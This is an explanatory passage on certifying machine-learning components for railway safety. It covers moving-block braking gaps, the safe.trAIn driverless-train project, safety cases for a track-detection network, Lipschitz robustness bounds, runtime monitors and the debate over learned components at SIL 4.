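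Suppose both trains travel at 160 km/h. The rear train reacts after two seconds and is certain to brake at 0.7 m/s² or more.

| Assumption about the front train | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| It can stop instantly | 1,500 metres |
| It brakes at up to 1.2 m/s² | 680 metres |
| It brakes at exactly 0.7 m/s² | 90 metres |

The gains are large, but they depend on assuming that the front train can't stop faster than its brakes allow. Railways have traditionally refused to assume this, because a train that derails or hits a lorry on a level crossing may stop far sooner. The gains also shrink at junctions. When the two trains take different routes, the points have to move between them. Until the points have locked, the rear train must be able to stop before reaching them, so it needs almost the full braking distance again.

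A railway seeking approval could hardly cite an existing system with the same risks, so it would need an explicit risk estimate. A learned controller would make that estimate even harder to produce, because the controller would have to keep a convoy string-stable as well as prevent collisions.

A promising alternative to training a network freely is to compute driving strategies from a formal model. Seisenberger and colleagues describe work that did this for moving block, using a tool called Uppaal Stratego to find safe and efficient strategies. Such strategies tend to be very large tables, so the researchers suggest turning them into decision trees that people can read, but how to certify the result remains open.

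### The safe.trAIn project

Germany's safe.trAIn project tried to work out what a safety case for AI on a driverless regional train would look like. It ran from January 2022 to March 2025 (Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*). The partners included Siemens, research institutes, standards bodies and assessors. According to *VDE Schlussbericht safe.trAIn* (Heusinger, Serifsoy and colleagues, 2026), the project analysed the relevant standards, designed a safety architecture, set up a virtual test field and developed a concept for demonstrating safety.

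The train's perception system includes a track detector, a network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) uses it to show how to build the argument. The developer starts with a list of known weaknesses of AI. For each one that matters, the developer sets a goal, derives checkable requirements from it, and gathers evidence that they are met. The paper does this for inaccurate labels in the training data, problems with synthetic images and lack of robustness.

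For inaccurate labels, a hypothetical goal would be that labelling errors do not make the detector miss the track. The requirement would be that fewer than one track pixel in 1,000 has the wrong label, and the evidence would be a random sample that two people have labelled independently.

The method is useful because an assessor can check each step and see which weaknesses the developer has considered. But a list of well-handled weaknesses does not give a failure rate per hour. Suppose the detector labels 99.9% of pixels correctly. With a camera three metres above the rails and a 50-degree view, the track between 300 and 400 metres ahead fills about 40 of the image's two million pixels. The detector could still miss that stretch in every image, and the train might then ignore a person standing there.

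TÜV Rheinland InterTraffic took part as an assessor. It studied what a safety case for such a train must contain, evaluated measures for using machine learning in safety-critical rail functions, and reviewed an example safety case. Both sides probably learned more than they would have if the assessor had reviewed a finished product, because it could raise objections while the method was still changing.

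An example safety case is far from an approval. The project validated its driverless system in a virtual test field, so the results may not fully carry over to real operation. It also focused mainly on perception by a single train. Coordinating several trains with learned controllers would require further safety arguments about how the trains affect one another.

### Can learning enter the highest safety level?

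Current standards support the case for keeping learned components out of railway systems. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) reports that deep learning still has no standard route to certification in rail, and Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how to verify machine-learned components in safety-critical systems. Railways are also already very safe, so a learned component at SIL 4 would have to do something that conventional software cannot to justify its use.

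Others believe that learned components can be approved with better methods of proof. Braband and Schäbe argue that developers may get approval faster by working within today's standards than by demanding new ones, provided they find a suitable analytical model of the data. Seisenberger and colleagues, by contrast, think AI components will require changes to the CENELEC standards or supplementary standards. They point to a study that used UL 4600 as a supplement for autonomous freight and metro trains.

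Lefebvre Renard and colleagues recommend networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant K, which limits how fast the output can change. If the network's score for "track clear" is 0.6 above the threshold and K is 2, no change to the image smaller than

0.6 / 2 = 0.3

can reverse the answer. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes. In a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by 0.003 already reaches 0.3. The guarantee therefore covers slight camera noise but not fog. It also shows only that the answer is stable, and a network can be stably wrong.

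They also want developers to define the operating conditions precisely, using a 2025 German specification for AI in rail, DIN DKE SPEC 99004. A monitor could then detect when the train leaves those conditions and trigger a fallback.

Another approach is to check the network's output instead of proving the network correct. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) does this for a train in a shunting yard, whose image-recognition network is too complex to verify with formal methods alone. A formal model of the steering system acts as a shield, and a small conventional monitor checks the network's detections. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) applies such a monitor to shunting signs and reports that it gives strong confidence in the network's detections, but that the project needs other measures for signs the network misses.

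Missed objects matter most in obstacle detection. A monitor can verify a report of a person at 200 metres by checking that spot, but to verify that nobody is on the track, it has to search the whole track itself. A second sensor that works differently, such as radar or lidar, can do part of that search. The developer then has to show how often both sensors miss the same object, such as a child in heavy snow, and this requires the same kind of field data as before.

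The two positions are closer than they look, because most of the proposed methods apply the strongest proof to a small conventional component next to the neural network. The case for keeping learning out of interlockings is convincing. Driverless trains on open lines will probably need some learning, and railways could start with slow movements in depots, where a train that detects an obstacle late can still stop in time. Learned dispatching doesn't need to wait for any of this, as long as the interlocking can refuse any request and the planner has no access to any override.
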